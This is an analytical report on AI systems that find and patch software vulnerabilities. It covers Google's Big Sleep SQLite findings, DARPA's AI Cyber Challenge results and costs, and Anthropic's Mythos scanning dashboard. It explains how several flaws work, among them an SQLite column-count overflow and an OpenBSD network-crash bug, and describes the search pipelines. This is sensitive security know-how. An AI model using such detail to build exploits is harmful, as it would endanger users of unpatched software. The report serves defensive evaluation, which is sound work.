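One short query was enough to trigger the flaw, and SQLite is among the most heavily fuzzed programs, so Project Zero investigated why no fuzzer had caught it. The reasons were mostly gaps in how SQLite was being fuzzed. OSS-Fuzz built its SQLite target without the `generate_series` extension, so it never ran the faulty function. Another fuzz target contained an older version of the function that predated the mistake. A third setup could have tested the same command-line program that the agent used, but few people seemed to be running that setup. The mistake was also recent, so fuzzers had not had years to find it.

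The team then tried to find the flaw with AFL, a well-known fuzzer. They followed SQLite's own instructions, used the command-line program, and included the words `generate_series` and `rowid` in the starting inputs. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on one processor core. The team also added the words to AFL's dictionary, a list of terms that the fuzzer inserts into its inputs. They concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from a query very close to one that triggers it.

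AFL failed partly because code coverage gave it no guidance. A query with a condition on an ordinary column can run the same line of `seriesBestIndex` as a query with a condition on the ROWID. The two differ only in the value of a variable, so AFL gives no priority to a query that nearly triggers the flaw. AFL also alters its inputs without regard to SQL's grammar, and SQLite's parser rejects most of the results before they reach the relevant code.

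This is good evidence that the usual fuzzing setups would have been slow to find this particular flaw, but weak evidence about fuzzing in general. 150 CPU-hours is tiny beside the hundreds of thousands of hours that OSS-Fuzz had spent on some projects, and the team did not report trying a fuzzer that generates valid SQL. It also did not say how much computing the agent had used, so the experiment cannot show which method needed less computing. At the time, the team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

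The post also suggests that agents and fuzzers may run out of bugs at different points. AFL found bugs in SQLite easily in 2015, when its creator, Michal Zalewski, wrote about using it on SQLite. The team thought AFL had reached saturation after years of further fuzzing. Groß's later comparison on Chrome's JavaScript engine fits this idea.

### CVE-2025-6965

Google's second SQLite claim is much harder to check than its first. Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, announced in *A summer of security* on 15 July 2025 that Big Sleep had found a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers and at risk of being exploited. Walker wrote that Google had predicted the flaw's imminent use and "cut it off beforehand". Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw.

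In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers, had seen signs that some were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but could not identify it. The group passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google would not say who the attackers were or what the indicators were.

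Joyce (2025), who runs the threat intelligence group, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person in Big Sleep's place would have had to pore over two versions of the source code to find the flaw. The clue may therefore have narrowed the search to comparing those two versions, though Joyce did not say so outright.

Google refused to give SecurityWeek technical details for *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, which appeared that month. It published an advisory on 25 August, which Coopersmith (2025) reproduced in *SQLite*, a post to a public security mailing list. The flaw affects aggregate queries, which calculate values such as totals or averages over many rows. SQLite numbers the columns that such a query refers to and stores each number in a 16-bit field, whose maximum value is 32,767. If the query refers to more columns than that, the number wraps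 round and becomes negative. SQLite then uses it as a position in an array and writes outside the array, much as it did in the 2024 flaw.

The advisory explains the bug but does not describe the indicators, what the agent received or how many attempts it made. Its dates also conflict with SQLite's. Google gives 28 June for its report and 30 June for the fix, while SQLite dates the fix to 27 June and the release containing it to 28 June. On either account, a fix was public about two weeks before Google announced the success.

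The official CVE record also gives Big Sleep less credit than the announcement does. It names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep", according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025). This fits the spokesperson's account of people using the agent to follow up a clue better than it fits the idea that Big Sleep made the discovery on its own.

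"Critical" also overstated the flaw's severity. Google's own score in the CVE record is 7.2 out of 10, or "high", and the Linux distributor Red Hat rated the flaw "Important" rather than "Critical" in *CVE-2025-6965* because it is relatively difficult to trigger. An attacker must first be able to run arbitrary SQL commands. SQLite's developers argue that few applications allow this, and that an application that allows it by accident already has a serious flaw. They have long complained that CVEs exaggerate the danger of SQLite bugs. If attackers were preparing to use this flaw, they presumably knew of a product in which they could run such commands, but Google has not named one.

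It is unclear from later reports whether Google prevented an attack. In July 2025, SecurityWeek found no reports of attackers exploiting any SQLite flaw, and the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws listed none. In April 2026, CISA recorded that a demonstration of CVE-2025-6965 existed but recorded no active exploitation. One would expect this whether Google had stopped an attack in time or no attack had been imminent.

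The fix in SQLite did not immediately protect everyone, because many products contain their own copy of the program. The US vulnerability database, as reproduced by CIRCL, lists Apple's phone and computer operating systems as vulnerable until version 26, released in September 2025. Siemens had to update two industrial products. In September 2026, more than a year after the fix, Red Hat's data still marked nine product entries as affected and 1,151 as fixed. Attackers who already had a working exploit could have kept using it against unpatched products for weeks or months after June 2025.

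An outsider can therefore be confident that the flaw was real and that SQLite's developers fixed it promptly, but has only Google's word that attackers knew about it and were about to use it. Google has a plausible reason not to describe the indicators, since doing so could teach attackers how to avoid leaving them. But without a description, outsiders can't judge how much the agent contributed. Its achievement was much greater if the indicators pointed only to SQLite as a whole than if they pointed to a few hundred changed lines, where a skilled person might have found the bug in an afternoon.

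### Twenty reports and a few credits

Google announced its first public batch of Big Sleep findings on 4 August 2025. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security, said the company had reported 20 vulnerabilities. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, most were in open-source software, including the image editor ImageMagick and the audio and video library FFmpeg. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* lists others in the Redis database, a JavaScript engine, a graphics layer, printing software and a tool for transforming XML documents. FFmpeg's volunteers later quarrelled publicly with Google over its AI-generated reports.

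*Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that Big Sleep found and reproduced each flaw without help, and that a person checked each one before Google reported it. All 20 were therefore confirmed, at least by Google's own judgement. Their impact ratings ranged from low to high. Google could announce the flaws before maintainers had fixed them because Big Sleep had joined Project Zero's trial of publishing a notice about a week after each report. According to Willis, each notice names the project, the product and the dates but withholds the technical details.

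Apple's release notes are better evidence that flaws were removed, because they come from the company that shipped the fixes. In November 2025, Apple credited Big Sleep with five flaws in WebKit, the open-source engine of its Safari browser. The flaws could crash the browser or corrupt its memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). In January 2026, Apple added a sixth credit to its *About the security content of Safari 26.2*, for a flaw that could reveal part of an application's internal state to a malicious web page.

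Google does not appear to have announced a new total since reporting 20 flaws in August 2025, or to have said how many of those 20 have been fixed. Its public issue tracker lists findings one at a time as Google discloses them. In *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (2026), Google praised the "incredible success" of Big Sleep and the patch-writing agent CodeMender in protecting its own systems, including Chrome. Paganini (2026) reported in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* that the browser's security team built another Gemini-based agent in early 2026, which makes Big Sleep's share of the work on Chrome hard to separate out.

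Nobody can reconstruct the total from CVE records either. The records have no standard label for flaws that AI found, as Google's threat analysts point out in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Their free-text credits name Big Sleep for the WebKit flaws but a person for the 2025 SQLite flaw, so a search for Big Sleep would miss the SQLite flaw. Project Zero's public table of its 2026 reports covers only the team's own work and doesn't mark which flaws an AI found.

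### The missing denominator

Google has not published in any of these accounts what Big Sleep costs to run, how many of its runs fail or how many of its candidates turn out to be false. The 2024 post describes one "successful run" without giving the number of other runs or the number of commits the team tried. Without these figures, readers can't estimate how many real flaws the agent finds for a given amount of money or computing. At a hypothetical $2 per run, for example, finding the SQLite flaw would have cost $100 if it took 50 runs and $100,000 if it took 50,000, and Google's description is consistent with either.

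The closest thing to a published failure rate comes from Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model used for the 2024 find, failed on 42% of the harder benchmark programs with 20 attempts at each. Every program was small and contained a flaw. The model's failure rate on commits to a real database was probably far higher, since most commits have no undiscovered flaw nearby. Today's models are much stronger, so the score is a poor guide to what Big Sleep can do now.

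False alarms were probably less of a problem in the SQLite experiment than for OSS-Fuzz-Gen. The agent had to make SQLite crash and did so with an ordinary query, so it could not cause a false crash by misusing an internal function. A person still had to judge whether the crash mattered for security, because an assertion can fail without putting anyone at risk. Google has not said how much time its researchers spent on such checks, or how many candidates they rejected before announcing the first 20.

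## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) measured how many flaws AI systems missed and how much their searches cost. Google has not published either figure for Big Sleep. DARPA ran the two-year competition with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects, kept a list of them, and recorded what each system spent.

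In an ordinary search, nobody knows how many flaws the code contains, so nobody can tell what share an agent has found. If organisers plant 63 flaws and competitors find 54, researchers know that the competitors missed nine and can study why. The projects also contained real flaws that the organisers did not know about, and nobody knows how many of those remain.

### The semifinal and the final

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024. The organisers had planted 59 flaws in five projects, including SQLite and the web server nginx. According to DARPA (2024), the teams' systems found 22 of these and patched 15. They also found one real bug, which led Big Sleep's team to examine SQLite.

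Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. Most of them belonged to three of the finalist teams or to the company that organised the final. The 63 planted flaws were spread over 48 scored challenges, built from 14 projects in C and 10 in Java. These ranged from libexif, with 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million. DARPA's total of 54 million lines appears to count some projects more than once, because the 24 projects add up to less than 10 million and Wireshark appeared in seven challenges.

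In 16 of the challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project, and in the other 32 it had six hours to find flaws introduced by a particular code change. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models over the round, which lasted about 143 hours. Every scored project came with fuzz targets, so the systems did not have to write their own.

A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. Both awards shrank by up to half as the deadline approached. Systems could also score by judging whether static-analysis warnings were genuine, and by correctly matching their crashes, patches and warnings to one another. The organisers then multiplied each challenge's points by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. A system with 90% correct submissions lost almost nothing, while one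 with 40% lost 13% of its points. Theori, the company whose tool later found Copy Fail, would have come second without this penalty. It came third and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

### How the winning system worked

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with its system Atlantis. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system handled a challenge.

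Atlantis first compiled the project in several ways and divided its budget among its components. For a C project, it ran three fuzzers side by side and passed useful inputs between them, because each fuzzer works well on different kinds of code.

Language models supplied the fuzzers with better starting inputs. They read the fuzz target, worked out the expected input format and wrote Python scripts to generate suitable data. For the toy parser described earlier, such a script would produce the letter N, a length and a name, so the fuzzer would not have to find the N by chance. Other model-based agents picked out suspicious functions and tried to write inputs that would crash the program directly. Failed attempts went to the fuzzers, which could vary them.

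Static analysis helped direct the search. In Java projects, it located calls to risky functions, such as those that send commands to a database, and measured how close each input came to reaching one. The fuzzer then favoured the inputs that came closest. Maps of function calls also helped the agents trace a route from the fuzz target to a suspected flaw.

Atlantis reran every crashing input to confirm the crash. If the challenge concerned a change to the code, Atlantis also checked that the older version did not crash on the same input. It then compared the crash reports to remove duplicates. Kim and colleagues' incomplete logs show 1,003 crashing inputs, of which 118 passed the organisers' checks. According to the official results, Atlantis found 43 distinct flaws.

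Eight agents with different designs then tried to patch the confirmed flaws. Atlantis applied each proposed patch, rebuilt the project, reran the crashing inputs and ran the project's tests. A model also judged whether the patch fixed the cause of the crash. Atlantis never submitted a patch for a flaw it could not trigger, whereas Theori's system submitted some, three of which were correct according to Team Atlanta.

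The models therefore wrote inputs, suggested where flaws might be and wrote patches. Fuzzers, sanitizers, compilers and test suites did most of the checking.

### Planted flaws found and patched

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 43 are 68% of the flaws planted and 80% of those found, though DARPA describes them as 68% of the flaws "identified". Early reports gave lower percentages because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70.

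Each system alone found fewer flaws than the systems did together. Even Atlantis found at most 68% of the planted flaws, since its 43 finds appear to include some real ones. The systems found 37% in the semifinal, but that figure is only loosely comparable because the two rounds had different flaws and rules.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of this needed a language model. They ran ordinary fuzzers on the targets that could reach a planted flaw, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per target, and repeated this three times. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competitors found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzers missed. Fifteen of those 22 were in challenges about a particular code change, where a model could read the changed lines and work out an input to trigger the flaw. Others lay behind conditions that random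 changes to an input rarely satisfy, such as a requirement for validly compressed data.

Those 22 flaws are the best evidence in the competition that models helped. Three teams that used little beyond basic fuzzing and models each found several of them. But the team 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on fuzzing and spent only $1,100 on models, found 41 flaws, two fewer than Atlantis.

Some of the missed flaws required an input to pass through several steps of encryption and encoding, and the models' errors built up over those steps. Others were in a single fuzz target for PDFBox, a library for PDF files, where one easily triggered timeout kept stopping the fuzzer before it reached deeper flaws.

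Many failures were unrelated to finding flaws. Wireshark's compiled fuzz targets needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably explains why the systems from Theori and Trail of Bits stopped scoring partway through. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reliable system using only ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

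### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

The organisers reviewed patches by hand after the final, because a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. In the toy parser, for example, enlarging the buffer from 8 bytes to 16 would stop the crash caused by a nine-byte name, but a 17-byte name would still overflow it.

Patches that pass automatic checks are often wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a crashing input for each planted flaw. Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed the checks, and experts judged 20 of them wrong. The best-performing competitors had lower error rates, but 16% of the patches counted for Atlantis and 21% of those counted for Trail of Bits were still wrong.

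Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the exercise with ten combinations of newer models and agents. The best combination correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33 for the 2025 version of Claude Code. About 20% of its passing patches were still wrong. Across all ten combinations, faulty patches most often removed the flaw but changed the program's normal behavior. Maintainers would still have to read such patches closely, although a crashing input and a draft fix should save them some work.

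### Real flaws in the same code

The competitors also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and found that the systems had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, which describes the follow-up, reports that the security firm Ada Logics had by then reproduced 27.

Some of the reproduced flaws were not worth reporting. Developers had already removed some by changing the code, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one. Others did not count as security flaws under the project's own rules. For example, Apache POI, a library for Office documents, warns users that a malformed document may cause any kind of exception, so an input that only causes an exception is not considered a security flaw. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 were left after these exclusions or how many the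 maintainers fixed. The final is therefore a good measure of how many planted flaws were found, but it does not give a clear count of real flaws removed.

### What each find and patch cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task", much less than the cost of finding a new flaw. In the slides that DARPA's programme manager presented, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Carney), the $152 covers any successful submission, which could be a crashing input, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a correct match between them. The slides put total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' figures contain only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed. Repeated discoveries probably account for much of the gap, since Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 inputs for one planted flaw.

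It is more useful to measure each team's spending per distinct vulnerability it found and per patch the judges accepted. The table gives both, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures.

| Team | Spending | Flaws found | Patches accepted | Cost per find | Cost per accepted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 43 | 31 | $2,400 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 28 | 19 | $1,400 | $2,100 |
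| Theori | $31,800 | 34 | 20 | $900 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 28 | 14 | $2,700 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | 28 | 11 | $2,100 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 41 | 3 | $1,000 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| All teams | $355,500 | 203 | 99 | $1,800 | $3,600 |

Both cost columns use a team's total spending, so adding them would count that spending twice. The high patch cost for 42-b3yond-6ug comes largely from a bug in its submission software.

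Several teams often found the same flaw. If each flaw, planted or real, is counted once, the seven systems spent about $4,500 per flaw found and $6,500 per flaw patched. More than three-quarters of the money went to cloud computing and the rest to language models.

None of these figures measures the cost of finding a new flaw in ordinary software. Dividing all the spending by the 25 real flaws gives about $14,000 each, but this is too high because much of the systems' work was on planted flaws. All the figures also leave out salaries, human review of patches and the credits teams used during development, which came to as much as $250,000 per team. For comparison, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports model fees in November 2026 that work out to about $1,270 per Linux kernel flaw.

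### Were the planted flaws too easy?

The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on past ones, so that models could not reproduce memorised answers. This made the flaws realistic in kind, but they were probably easier to find than those left in mature software. Each one was reachable from a fuzz target the organisers supplied, and nearly half were in a marked change of at most 1,407 lines. In Wireshark, systemd and one other project, the organisers deliberately made most flaws easy to find in order to test patching. A few were artificial back doors labelled "flag", which a patching agent could delete.

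Natural flaws in projects like these have already survived years of fuzzing and review, so an 86% success rate on planted flaws doesn't imply that a similar search would remove 86% of the flaws in real code. On the other hand, short deadlines and frequent breakdowns held the systems back, and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025.

### The released systems in 2026

All seven teams released their systems as open source, but few people could use them. Atlantis needed more than 20 cloud machines and the competition's own computing environment, which the organisers had shut down. In the talk *OSS-CRS*, Team Atlanta member Chin (2026) described the released systems as "largely unmaintained" and listed only two of the seven as active.

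The talk introduced a replacement framework that runs such systems on one computer. In the accompanying paper, *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) moved most of Atlantis's search software to the framework and tried it on eight live projects. Each search had 24 hours, 16 processor cores and a model budget of $50. The searches found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, for at most $40 each in model fees. That excludes computing and the time people spent reviewing patches. When the paper appeared in March, maintainers had fixed three of the ten bugs and confirmed one more. Woeste later reported a total of 25 flaws in 16 projects, with nine fixed.

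The Fuzzing Brain team has published a larger count. By its own count, it had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects by February 2026, and maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. The share patched is much higher than on Anthropic's dashboard, but the total is far smaller. The flaws vary in importance. Of the six in the printing system CUPS, two appear, judging by their names, to be mistakes in fuzzing code, which would not endanger CUPS users. The team does not give the cost of the campaign.

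DARPA offered finalists another $1.4 million in prizes for work on important real software. By March 2026, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 in prize money per flaw, which doesn't include the cost of the searches. Some of the 83 flaws probably also appear in the teams' own counts. The teams had to adapt their systems to find real flaws and to write reports that people could read.

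The competition was meant to help operators of critical infrastructure, but they have been slower to take part. Theori now sells vulnerability searches using Xint, but told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of these operators. Some operators lacked permission to use the tools, and others thought their own security staff were enough.

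## Anthropic's scans of open-source projects

The finalists in DARPA's competition later found dozens of real flaws, and Anthropic has reported thousands. Anthropic publishes running totals for each stage from suspected flaw to patch, so outsiders can estimate how quickly maintainers fix the flaws its models find.

### From Claude Opus 4.6 to the OSS Scanner

Anthropic described its early results in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the model wrote its own demonstration that a flaw in CGIF, a GIF image library, was real, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). The company's early research found over 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*.

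On 7 April, Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It gave access only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because attackers could use the model too. The partners searched their own software and have reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by late May, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, Anthropic added the OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings directly to maintainers who sign up.

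Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model had one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and the team graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. In the most serious grade, where an input takes complete control of the program, Opus 4.6 caused none and Mythos Preview caused ten.

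### How a search works and what it costs

The search procedure is simpler than Big Sleep's. Anthropic puts a project's source code and a working copy of the program in a container, a sealed environment with no internet access. It then starts Claude Code with a one-paragraph instruction that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. Like Big Sleep, the agent tests its guesses by running the program. If it finds a bug, it reports the bug with an input that demonstrates it and steps to reproduce it. Otherwise, it reports that it found nothing.

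Hundreds of agents with the same instruction would keep finding the same bugs, so Anthropic assigns each agent a different file. The model first scores every file from 1 to 5, and the agents start with the highest-scoring files. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses data from the internet might get a 5. Another agent then reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting, which filters out flaws that would affect almost nobody.

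Google never disclosed how many runs Big Sleep needed to find its first SQLite flaw, but Carlini and colleagues give that number for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000, or less than $20 each on average, and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but no one could know in advance which run would succeed, so the $20,000 total better reflects the cost of finding it. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost roughly $500.

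The OpenBSD flaw combined two mistakes in the code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. The code checked the end of each range of received data but not the start. This was normally harmless, but a start value far outside the expected range made a subtraction overflow, and the code then treated the value as both too low and too high. It ran a step that should have been unreachable and crashed. A reviewer could easily miss this because the two conditions seem to exclude each other.

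Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, the video library, cost about $10,000 and found several flaws, including a 16-year-old one in the decoder for the H.264 video format. The decoder divides each picture into numbered slices and records which slice each position belongs to. It used the number 65,535 to mean that a position belonged to no slice, but nothing prevented a picture from having a real slice with that number. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per picture, which probably explains why years of fuzzing missed the flaw. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

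Neither price appears to include the human work of checking and reporting the findings, and the dashboard lists no costs. Anthropic has paid for some of the repair work. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and then set up a fund with $35 million in credits for its models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

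### What each total on the dashboard means

The dashboard of 2 November 2026 lists 37,966 candidates, its largest total, which includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these candidates and confirmed 6,009, which gives the true positive rate of 94.2%.

Anthropic explains that this rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is rarely reachable. It is therefore not the share of findings that maintainers need to fix. The rate has also risen since 26 August, when it was 91.4%, with 5,008 findings reviewed and 4,576 confirmed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By November, the number reviewed had risen by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433, so some findings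 that had counted against the rate in August must have been confirmed later or dropped from the total.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that Anthropic had not published how often the model's unfiltered output is wrong. The 94.2% rate doesn't measure that error rate, because the firms review the most serious-looking findings first.

Claude is better at recognising real bugs than at rating their severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and high or critical. On the November dashboard, the firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude for 88% of 1,868 findings, but this probably overstates their agreement across all findings. The figure covers only the ledger, Anthropic's public list of findings it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritises severe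 flaws, so findings that the firms downgraded are probably less likely to be on that list. Even within this group, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings.

Maintainers disagree with Claude's severity ratings much more often. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Maintainers know how people use their software and may apply severity rules that Claude has not seen.

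Maintainers received reports of 5,087 flaws. Of these, 1,862 were reported after an outside firm's review and 3,225 without it, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for all findings. Up to 4,147 confirmed findings had not been reported after such a review. Some of these are duplicates, and others may have been reported without it, but Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

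Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 flaws, counting only patches that appeared after Anthropic sent its report. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of the programme's impact than true positives, although patches lag behind the reports. The totals of 5,087 and 629 were still current on 30 November, when EconoTimes published them in *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

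### Twenty-one reports and three patches a day

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported another 3,491 flaws and maintainers patched another 532, or about 21 reports and 3 patches a day. The number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled.

The table also includes figures for late August. The published accounts omit the dashboard's total for reports on that date, so the table uses the number of flaws that Garrity found marked in the ledger as reported or fixed.

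| | 22 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | About 1,900 | 4,458 |

Anthropic reported an average of 21 flaws a day, but the rate rose from about 7 a day until late August to about 41 a day after that. Maintainers patched 3.4 a day in the first period and 3.1 in the second. Patches take time, so some of the autumn's reports may still lead to a rise in patching, but there was no sign of one by November.

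The queue for human review also grew. Between late August and November, Claude produced about 174 candidates a day and the outside firms reviewed about 20. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to work through the candidates that nobody had reviewed or sent directly to maintainers. In June, Garrity had estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send its backlog to maintainers.

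These rates are approximate because Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from the November totals but not from the May figure. Removing them from the May figure could only lower it, so this difference in counting doesn't explain the growth in reports.

The dashboard's total leaves out some of the reports that maintainers received. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports by early October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A month later, the dashboard counted 3,225, so about a third of the reports seem to have been dropped from the total. The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates. If most of these had already gone to maintainers, they have received closer to 31 reports a day since May than 21.

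### Anthropic's reasons for the low number of patches

As of May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic gave three reasons: most reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them time to design patches.

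The first reason was sensible in May but explains much less now. By 20 August, all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark. Even if all 629 patches counted in November had fixed flaws from that group, 967 would have remained unpatched, apart from any that Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the deadline without being disclosed. Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days before it would publish the reports.

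Many of the newer flaws may not have reached their disclosure deadlines yet, since more than half of the 5,087 reports went out after late August. But many of those reports had no human review, and findings from the OSS Scanner have no mandatory deadline unless Anthropic later validates them.

Nobody outside Anthropic can measure the second reason, unannounced fixes. Anthropic uses Claude to look for them, and its "patched upstream" count includes flaws whose maintainers never replied. Even if Anthropic had missed one patch for every patch it counted, three-quarters of the reported flaws would still be unpatched.

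The third reason fits the November figures better. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports but patched at most 629 of those flaws, leaving at least 3,006 unpatched. Lack of time is one likely cause. In May, Anthropic said severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it doesn't show how long the rest will take.

Maintainers may also have decided that some reports did not need a patch, which is not one of the three reasons Anthropic gives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by 6 November, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low-severity flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. One project can't show how common this is, but if other maintainers have had similar results, there are considerably fewer dangerous flaws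 than unpatched reports.

Anthropic says it will agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending a large number of findings to one project, and will include a patch or other mitigation where possible. For reports it sends from January, it aims to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a response, instead of 30. Contacting a coordinator sooner may help with the 1,452 flaws in the November count that no maintainer had acknowledged, but it won't give maintainers the time they need to write and test patches.

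### The OSS Scanner and its trial

Anthropic finds candidate flaws faster than it can review them, so it lets maintainers opt in to receive reports directly, before the outside firms or anyone else has checked them. When it announced this service on 8 October, it had over 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A project that enrols receives an initial bundle of reports, followed by periodic scans for new flaws and any that earlier scans missed.

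Anthropic modelled the service on OSS-Fuzz and uses similar entry criteria, which favour established projects that many others depend on. To enrol, maintainers submit a configuration file and a test environment without internet access. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports 116 applications by the time of the announcement. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. This excludes projects with too few people to handle the reports they already have.

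Anthropic tested an early version by asking penetration testers, specialists who look for ways to break into systems, to assess 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. The results appear in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*:

| Assessment | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's disclosure criteria | 85 | 88% |
| Real, but a duplicate of a known issue or another finding | 11 | 11% |
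| Invalid | 1 | 1% |

One invalid finding in 97 is a far better result than curl's, but the two results measure different things. The testers applied Anthropic's disclosure criteria, while Stenberg applied curl's own definition of a vulnerability. Help Net Security also notes Anthropic's warning that reports can be wrong about a project's security assumptions, and an outside tester could easily make the same mistake.

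The trial also covered too few findings per project, about two, to show how many duplicates a project would receive from a full scan. Of the trial's findings, 11% were duplicates. When Anthropic sent unreviewed reports in bulk, about three times that share later dropped out of its total.

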